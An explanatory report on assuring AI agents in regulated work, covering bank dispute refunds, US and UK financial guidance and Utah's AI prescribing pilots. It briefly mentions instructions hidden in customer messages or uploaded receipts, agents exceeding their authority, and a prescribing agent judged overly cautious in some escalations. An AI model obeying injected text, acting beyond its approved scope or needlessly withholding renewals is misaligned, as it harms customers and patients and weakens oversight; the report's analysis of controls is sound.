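# Assurance and accountability for AI agents in regulated, high-stakes work

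## What it means to assure an agent in regulated work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, with some freedom to choose the steps. Banks, clinics and law firms use agents to refund customers, renew prescriptions and draft claims. The law restricts who may do work in these fields and holds firms accountable for how they do it. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. To assure an agent, an organisation therefore has to state what the agent may do and gather evidence that it stays within those limits. It also has to decide in advance who is accountable if the agent goes beyond them.

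### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from fixed automation

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA finds that most definitions describe agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses similar wording in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

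In this invented example, a bank uses an AI agent supplied by a software company to handle 10,000 card disputes a month. A dispute begins when a customer objects to a card payment, perhaps because the goods never arrived or the shop charged her twice. The agent may refund up to £200 on its own and sends other cases to staff.

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that a shop charged her £64 twice. A chatbot could explain how disputes work and draft a complaint for her, but a person would still have to act on it. Fixed automation, which banks had long before language models, would apply the same rule every time, such as reversing one of two charges if a shop made both for identical amounts within ten minutes. It is predictable but cannot handle cases its programmers did not foresee.

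The agent works in a loop. A language model reads its instructions and the customer's message, then requests a tool, such as a search of her card transactions. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose the next step, as no one has written the sequence in advance. It might ask for a receipt, look up the shop's earlier refunds or call the refund tool. When the refund tool runs, money moves and the bank's ledger changes.

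The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, reserves the word "agent" for systems that use what they retrieve inside a loop of planning and acting. Many chatbots can search, but that alone does not make them agents. The definition comes from *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which is a discussion document, not policy. According to IMDA, most systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. It also warns that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent does. The hypothetical bank could sensibly leave double charges to the ten-minute rule and keep the agent for disputes that somebody has to read.

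An agent that chooses its own steps can fail in new ways. The model may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, and an early mistake can carry through every later step. How much harm follows depends on what the agent can access. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human involvement. They divide each into five levels. Payments and final filings are at the top level of agency because they are hard to undo, while a draft that a caseworker can still amend is one level down. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval does not make a payment any easier to recover.

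The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar view in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued that November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify risk by potential consequences, how much agency they give the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

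A real case from IMDA is at the safer end of that comparison. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and to draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff check the memo and make every decision. The invented bank's agent could do more direct damage even if it ran on a much weaker model, because it pays out money.

### What regulated work already asks of people

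A clerk who settles card disputes at a bank works under requirements much older than AI. The bank needs authorisation to do business, and in medicine and law the individual usually needs a licence as well. The clerk's remit covers certain kinds of dispute up to a certain amount. She records on the file what she saw and what she decided. A supervisor takes the cases above her limit and checks some of the rest, and a named manager is accountable for the whole operation.

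These demands still apply when software does the clerk's job. The DRCF lists permissions, risk controls and accountability arrangements among the things a UK financial firm may need to consider before it deploys an agent. The UK's data protection regulator, one of the forum's members, stresses keeping records of the reasons for decisions. All four regulators agree that existing rules apply to agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for complying with them.

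An agent cannot meet the demands by itself. It holds no licence, and no regulator can strike it off. IMDA points out that agents' speed makes it difficult to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it causes harm. A clerk who misreads her remit gets through fewer files in the same time. The organisation has to build an equivalent for each demand, partly in software and partly in the staff around the agent. An agent with these equivalents in place is bounded, audited and designed to escalate.

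| What regulated work asks of a person | What the organisation supplies for an agent | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or authorisation | An authorisation of its own that covers the agent's activity | Bounded |
| Defined remit | A written scope, and software that blocks actions beyond it | Bounded |
| Records | A trail of the agent's inputs, its actions and the authority for them | Audited |
| Supervision | Staff who decide the cases the agent hands over, and independent checks on the rest | Designed to escalate; audited |
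| A named person who answers | People who approve the scope, decide the difficult cases and act on audit findings | All three |

The last row has no technical counterpart. Someone has to hold the job.

### Bounded, audited and designed to escalate

A bounded agent has a written scope, enforced by controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. The scope sets out the purposes, actions, data, amounts and conditions the organisation has approved for the agent. For example, a refund tool can enforce a £200 limit by rejecting any request above it. Safin and Balta call this technique tool fencing. The tool validates each request itself, so a request outside the permitted range fails before it has any external effect. Stating the limit in the agent's prompt is not enough, because the model may misapply the instruction and a fraudster's message may override it. IMDA prefers controls like this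 refund tool to instructions.

However, software rarely captures the whole scope. Suppose the bank had reserved suspected fraud cases for its staff. If the agent refunded £90 on such a case, the refund would pass the check on the amount but still be outside scope. An action is outside scope if the bank never approved the agent to take it, whether or not the software permits it. IMDA also counts an action as unauthorised if the agent takes it without the human approval that company policy requires.

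An agent counts as audited only if there is both an audit trail and an audit. The audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agent did, on what inputs and under whose authority. In the audit, someone independent of those who run the system examines it, or its controls, against stated criteria. Both are needed because a log that nobody reads is weak evidence, and without a log the auditor has to rely on what staff remember. The audit should also cover the staff. People tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past (automation bias), so IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human approvals still work.

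Escalation means handing a case or a proposed action to a person with the authority to decide it. The trigger may be a fixed rule, such as the £200 limit, or the agent's own assessment, for instance that the customer's story does not match the transaction record. Safin and Balta use "escalation" only for a pause that the agent initiates, and call a fixed pause a checkpoint. The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Escalation also requires staff to handle the queue, with enough time and information to refuse.

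The invented bank cannot rely on its £200 limit alone, even though the limit is the cheapest property to provide. The limit caps the loss from a single mistake but does much less to contain the total. If every dispute fell within the limit, the agent could pay out as much as £2 million in a month (10,000 × £200) without breaching it. If one refund in a hundred were wrong, the bank could lose up to £20,000 a month without triggering an alert, because each payment would be within the limit. To find that loss, the bank needs records and someone independent to examine them.

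Records come too late to save money a fraudster has already withdrawn. Escalation can fail because an agent that misjudges a dispute may also misjudge whether to ask for help, so the bank needs a limit that holds when the agent does not ask. Limits and records are not enough without escalation, because a customer with a £450 dispute would be refused and have nobody to decide her case.

The main objection to all this is the amount of human oversight it requires. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. Industry respondents told the DRCF that they could not realistically monitor every step when several agents work together, and suggested overseeing outputs and outcomes instead. This is a good argument for escalating fewer cases to a person, but a poor one for removing escalation altogether. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose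 agent sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible office. The original design allowed for an expert to approve every dispatch, but as accuracy improved, the body left that step out of the live system. The agent now hands over only the items on which its confidence is low. Mistakes are easier to correct there than with refunds, because an official who receives a misdirected email can fix the error, while someone who receives a wrong refund has a reason to keep it.

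### Who approves, who supplies and who examines

A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect, as when a £450 refund at the invented bank waits for a member of staff to approve it. A human on the loop monitors actions as they happen and can stop or reverse them. The bank's £64 refund goes out at once while a team leader watches a live screen, and she is on the loop only if she can still halt or recover the payment.

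Firms also review agents' work days later instead of monitoring it live, and neither term fits that practice. IMDA describes the IT helpdesk agent at Dayos, an automation company in Singapore. For about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, the agent resolves the issue with the user without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these tickets every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The fortnightly review is defensible because Dayos allows full automation only for fully reversible actions, a condition that refunds might not meet.

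The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer is the one that uses it. A bank that builds its own agent is both. Providers and deployers each control only part of what assurance requires. Providers can build in logging and emergency shutdown, while deployers decide what the agent may do to their customers and employ the people who handle difficult cases. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to find another solution or narrow the agent's use if a supplier discloses too little. How the law divides liability between the two is a separate question.

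Audit is only one way to get assurance, though people often treat the two as the same. Assurance is one of the six pillars of the OCC's framework, which describes it as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. That pillar includes internal audit, testing, documentation and vendor risk management. At the invented bank, an auditor who samples 200 past refunds can establish whether they followed the bank's policy. She learns little from them about how the agent would respond to a customer who hides instructions in an uploaded receipt, which somebody has to test. The OCC wrote its framework for examiners, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises clients that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. It is more useful as a list of the kinds of evidence an examiner may look for than as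 a set of rules.

### The order of the work

A firm starts with the rules of its sector, such as banking, investment, medicine or legal practice, because it cannot set a sensible scope for an agent until it knows which duties apply. It then defines the agent's purpose and permitted actions and assigns it to a risk tier, a class of uses that calls for a given strength of control, based mainly on what could go wrong. Engineers enforce the resulting limits outside the model. Next, the firm decides which cases the agent must hand to a person and measures the reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they detect. The firm must design the records before launch because testing and audit both rely on them, and nobody can reconstruct an action the system never logged. Some agents will still act outside their scope, and the firm must then contain the damage, put it right, and use the records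 to establish who is accountable.

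## Finding the duties that apply in banking and investment

Most of the law that applies to a bank's AI agent was written before such agents existed. American and British regulators have published a good deal about AI since late 2025, but they have added almost no binding rules. A firm can therefore mistake advice for law, or overlook an old duty because nobody has restated it for AI. For each document, a compliance officer needs to know whether it covers agents and what the regulator can do to a firm that does not follow it.

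### American guidance on models leaves agents out

Banks have long used statistical models to score borrowers and spot fraud. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that a bank can lose money by relying on a wrong model or by using a sound one for the wrong purpose. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve numbers the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduced it to national banks.

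The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance describes good practice in developing, validating, monitoring and governing such models, including those a bank buys from a vendor. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside the definition. The agencies also leave out generative AI (systems such as language models that produce new text or images) and agentic AI, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

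If the invented bank were in the United States, a tool that estimates the probability that a thief used a card would be a model under the guidance. The rule that reverses one of two identical charges within ten minutes would not, because it estimates nothing. The dispute agent would also fall outside the guidance, although it is the least predictable of the three. The bank would still have to manage the agent, but without the guidance its risk staff know best.

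The loss is limited because the guidance is not binding. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

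The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with its framework for examiners. The OCC notes in the framework that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The term "Super Intelligence" in the framework's title comes from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. It is the government's term for AI in general, so the title does not limit the framework to very powerful systems.

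The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column below draws on Morrison Foerster's summary of what a bank may do under each.

| Pillar | What it concerns | What a bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | Document what the agent is for, what it is not for, who may invoke it and when a person must review or suspend it |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit | Assess each use before launch and after a material change, including whether the bank can reverse the agent's actions |
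| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Give staff the practical ability to intervene, and treat broad tool access as something an attacker could exploit |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Keep a complete inventory, name an accountable executive and watch for rare, costly events as well as averages |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failure | Test how to suspend the agent and continue the work without it |
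| Assurance | Evidence that controls still work | Test the agent, keep documentation, check suppliers and commission internal audits |

Examiners should fit their work to the size of the bank and the consequences of each use. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because the OCC sees AI as adding to or changing risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. The framework also outlines risk tiers, which matter when a bank sets the agent's scope.

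Morrison Foerster has advised that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner who finds no inventory of agents cannot treat that gap alone as a breach of the framework. However, the bank's legal obligations are the same whether a clerk or an agent does the work. If an agent mishandles customers' disputes, the examiner can apply the laws on disputes and use the six pillars to help look for the cause. A bank that can answer questions under all six will probably have an easier examination, although the OCC does not promise this. The OCC calls the framework a living document, so it is likely to change.

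### What FINRA expects of investment firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) reminds firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The most relevant is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business.

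FINRA describes several risks specific to agents. An agent may act without a person's validation and approval, or go beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Long chains of reasoning can make its results hard to trace. It may disclose or misuse sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge a specialised task requires. A poorly designed reward function, which defines success during training, could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. The familiar problems of generative AI remain, including bias and invented facts.

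The words "actual or intended" matter because a person can grant more authority than she means to. A broker might give an agent access to the order system so that it can cancel duplicate orders. If that access also lets it place new orders, its actual authority is wider than the broker intended. FINRA's wording concerns the user, the person for whom the agent acts, but a firm must also consider what the firm itself has approved. For example, a customer might let an agent trade options on her behalf when the firm has approved it only for shares.

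FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI store logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people review outputs and check regularly for errors and bias. The version record matters because a supplier may update a model without the firm changing anything. If complaints then rise, the firm needs to know which version handled each case. For agents, FINRA says firms may consider how to monitor access to systems and data, track actions and decisions, restrict behaviour and decide where a human in the loop is necessary. Elsewhere in the report, it describes firms that give non-human accounts only the access they need.

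These are suggestions, and FINRA says the report creates no new requirements. The report also warns of possible failures more than it records actual ones. The firms FINRA surveyed mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so FINRA had limited experience of agents making trades. Rule 3110 does bind firms, though, and a broker-dealer that cannot say what its agent did on a given day will struggle to show that it supervised the agent.

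### The British approach relies on outcomes

Britain has no separate rulebook for AI in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, confirmed in September 2025 that it did not intend to write one. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes new webpage on its approach to AI* (2025), the FCA holds that existing frameworks already mitigate many of the risks. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, also argued that December that the technology changes "every three to six months", so detailed rules would soon be out of date.

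The American agencies gave a similar reason for leaving agents out of their April guidance. The FCA drew the opposite conclusion and kept agents under broad duties that mention no technology. These duties cover new kinds of systems as they appear, but firms have to work out for themselves what the duties require.

The main duty to retail customers is the Consumer Duty. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* adds that products must meet the needs of the customers they target and offer fair value. A firm could follow its own procedures and still fall short of the duty if customers suffer harm it should have foreseen. This is demanding for a firm that uses an AI agent, because more failures become foreseeable as regulators and researchers publish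 them.

Firms wanted help with this, and early in 2026 a House of Commons committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October the FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws its examples from supervision, discussions with industry and the regulator's own testing programmes for firms. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

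The examples add no new rules, but a firm would be unwise to ignore them. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Ropes & Gray (2026) had already cautioned in June that firms still face supervision even though there is no AI rulebook. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some lawyers warn of supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. These lawyers have an interest in predicting enforcement because they sell compliance advice, but the number of firms suggests that the FCA has been looking closely.

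### The FCA's page on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which it describes as a statement of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The OCC's framework, by contrast, creates no expectations for banks. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes these expectations in detail.

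A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an agent or buys one. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress. Showing this under stress is hard. For example, if a large online shop collapsed, 3,000 of the invented bank's customers might each dispute a £180 payment within a week. The agent could pay out £540,000 without any refund exceeding its £200 limit, and the bank would need to know beforehand whether anyone would notice or could slow the payments.

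The FCA also wants firms to prepare to deal with customers' own AI agents. A firm has to work out how it will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instruction, and what liabilities that might create. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the regulator's separate advice to consumers describes several ways of granting authority. For example, a customer can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits the customer has set. On 30 November, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, which again emphasised setting clear limits.

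Suppliers also need to check which duties apply to them. Authorisation depends on which activities Parliament has decided need it, so calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Business Quarter notes that a product can start outside regulation and come within it later, for example if an app that only presents general information about personal finance adds a button that moves money. A firm or supplier therefore needs to repeat the check whenever an agent gains a new tool.

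### Who answers personally, and for what

The British system places responsibility on individuals as well as on firms. Under the senior managers and certification regime, people in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has reminded firms that this applies when they use agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

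What counts as a reasonable step is much less clear. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. The article, whose headline refers to a "senior management accountability gap", appeared six days before the FCA's page on agents, which answers part of his complaint. Managers now know that their firms must understand an agent's autonomy, risks and controls, but they still do not know how much checking is enough.

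Suppose the responsible manager at the invented bank has staff check 50 random refunds each week, and one refund in a hundred is wrong. The sample will contain no wrong refunds in about 60 per cent of weeks (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Checking 300 refunds cuts that figure to about 5 per cent but takes six times as much work. The FCA's stated expectations don't specify which sample size is reasonable, and she may find out only after something has gone wrong.

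The FCA could reply that any number it chose would suit some firms badly and soon be out of date. Parts of the industry share that concern. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a response on behalf of banks, insurers and investment platforms, asks for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to AI, but warns against letting examples become prescriptive rules. The FCA would find it difficult to satisfy both requests fully.

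The FCA's case is stronger for firms than for individuals. A large bank can tolerate some uncertainty and improve its controls as it learns, but a manager whose career is at stake has good reason to want to know the standard in advance. Worked examples of reasonable steps for different kinds of agent would help without setting a single sample size for everyone. Until those exist, a manager's best protection is probably a dated record of what she knew about the agent, which controls she considered and why she thought them sufficient.

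### What this means for the card-dispute agent

The invented bank works in pounds and serves British customers, so the British duties bind it. It can borrow from the OCC and FINRA where their lists are more specific. It also has to check the material on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and is among the bodies in a survey of UK guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For the agent itself, the duties come to this:

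- The bank confirms that its authorisation covers everything the agent does, and checks again before adding a tool. If someone later proposed that the agent offer an overdraft to customers waiting for a refund, it would be arranging credit, which is a different activity from settling disputes.
- One senior manager's statement of responsibilities covers the agent. She can explain, without calling the software company, that it refunds up to £200 on its own, what could go wrong and how the bank would stop it.
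- The bank looks for harm to customers as well as losses to itself. The agent cannot reject a dispute, but it can keep asking for a receipt that a customer no longer has until she gives up. If that happened in 2 per cent of cases, 200 people a month would go without a decision and the bank's accounts would show no loss. Vulnerable customers may be the likeliest to give up, so the bank should track their results separately.
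- Customers can complain about what the agent did. In a 2024 account of the FCA's position, Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* notes that firms' complaints procedures must deal fairly with complaints about AI decisions. The staff who handle them need access to the agent's records and the power to change the result.
- The bank remedies harm it finds. If a faulty update made the agent refund too little for a fortnight, the bank would trace everyone affected and pay the difference, including to customers who never complained.
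- The bank can operate without its supplier. At 10,000 disputes a month, a three-day outage would leave about 1,000 cases waiting. The contract can oblige the software company to restore the service, but the bank still needs staff who remember how to settle a dispute by hand.
- It keeps the logs and version records that FINRA suggests, even though FINRA has no authority over it, because it will need them to show the FCA how its controls worked.
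- It decides how to treat a dispute that a customer's own agent submits. Before any money moves, the bank needs to know that the customer authorised the claim and that the refund will go to her account.

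## Finding the duties that apply in medicine and legal practice

A licence to practise medicine belongs to an individual doctor, whereas a bank's authorisation belongs to the bank, which can move dispute work from one clerk to another as it likes. A licensing board can take away a doctor's licence if her work falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would do for the same patient. She is also responsible for the assistants she supervises. Lawyers have similar personal duties, although in England the regulator authorises law firms as well as individual solicitors.

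An AI agent cannot hold such a licence. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that Utah's laws on licensing and remote prescribing are based on the assumption that only licensed humans prescribe. An agent doing reserved work therefore needs either a licensed professional to take responsibility for the work or special permission from whoever enforces the licensing law. Law firms have mostly relied on a supervising lawyer. Utah has tried special permission but still requires a doctor's name on every prescription.

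### How Utah sets a licensing rule aside

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax a state rule for a limited time, which the state calls regulatory mitigation. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the work must also sign, and in medicine that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. It lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

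The office first reviews a proposal itself and then brings in outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. After discussing the reviewers' findings with the office, the applicant has to provide its insurance policy, a list of the tests it has run and a working demonstration for the office to attack. The office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo, and it has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far.

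Three of the pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Nolla Health and Expect Fitness systems go further by assessing a new problem and choosing a treatment (acne creams for Nolla, physiotherapy exercises for Expect Fitness). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three pilots the state had approved that October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

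### Renewing a prescription

Doctronic signed the first agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The company's agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The list of drugs it may renew began with 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches, were later removed.

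The proposal attached to the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the agent renews a prescription. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The agent reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, it asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and overdue laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the agent sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Cases that are complex or raise a safety concern go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

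Doctors were to approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step, so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions of its own before the state considers moving it to the next step. The change is sensible because doctors would learn little about how the agent handles antidepressants from 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets.

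Each renewal carries a doctor's name, but under the October 2025 agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the agent and serves only as the named prescriber. She loses this protection if she deals directly with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must insure itself or carry malpractice cover that includes AI. An injured patient can therefore still pursue the named doctor, but the licensing division has much less power to discipline her over these renewals.

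### What the renewal pilot has found

After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its agent and its clinicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they attacked the system, though the state judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the danger to ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

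Results from the first five months came out in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. For the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the strength of the result, because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated and so could only raise the total.

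The agent did not recommend renewal in the other 28 per cent. When it escalated on clinical grounds, doctors agreed with 69 per cent of its decisions and thought the other 31 per cent overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would remove some needless work, but it would also change the agent that doctors had been checking, so the 91 per cent might not hold for the extra approvals.

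Doctronic's own doctors produced these figures from a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on information the agent had gathered, so they might have had no way to notice if it failed to ask about a symptom. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, so the published results don't cover the more independent agent that the agreement allows for later.

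### Why physicians objected

The strongest protest came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps to regulate the profession. On 20 April 2026 it called for the programme's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

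Others shared parts of this concern. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the American Medical Association and other groups urged caution when the pilot began. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that pilots of this design make human review intermittent. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, the risk may be greater with drugs that need frequent dose changes, or with patients whose condition can change quickly.

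The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test and that the state has no financial interest in the result. In May the office also examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of that access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription.

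The dispute centres on that comparison. The board described how a renewal ought to happen, while Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, an agent that asks about side effects could be more careful than a busy surgery and still fall short of the board's standard. Missing a renewal and approving one can both put a patient at risk. A patient who runs out of apixaban, a blood thinner on the approved list, loses its protection against stroke, but if her kidneys have got worse, she may need a different dose. The published agreement rates cannot show whether patients do better with the agent, because nobody has yet compared their health with that of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

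The board and the state now have a joint working group that reviews new proposals before approval. Deployers would do well to consult the profession's licensing body before launch, since it is likely to learn of the deployment anyway.

### Writing the first prescription

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99 a month, prove their identity, give consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the agent produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Nolla says it is the first US company to get a state regulator's permission for AI to issue initial prescriptions.

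The agent can prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot order pills, hormonal treatment or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block or escalate any case in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These rules make the agent bounded, although the hard stop for pregnancy presumably relies on the patient's own answer.

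Physicians do less as the pilot advances:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Those who follow | A physician reviews at least 10 per cent each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None stated |

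To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It cannot advance just because time has passed. Doctronic's early rate of 91 per cent would have fallen below the 95 per cent threshold, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The largest change is from the first stage to the second. Physicians are in the loop in the first stage, but in the second a patient may have used a cream for six days before anyone looks at her case. That delay is tolerable for a mild skin treatment but would be much harder to defend for apixaban.

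A hundred patients is also a small basis for the change. A serious reaction that affected one patient in 200 would more likely than not fail to appear in the first 100. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests can uncover many wrong recommendations, but they can't show how real patients' skin will react.

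The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, makes the company fully responsible for running and monitoring the service. Nolla must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The agent then loses its autonomy until further notice, and physicians review every case. Patients can reach a doctor at any hour without paying extra. Nolla's terms of use cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the agent's outputs.

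### When the software is also a medical device

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, and software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA explains the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

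- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about a patient, and does not advise the patient directly.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

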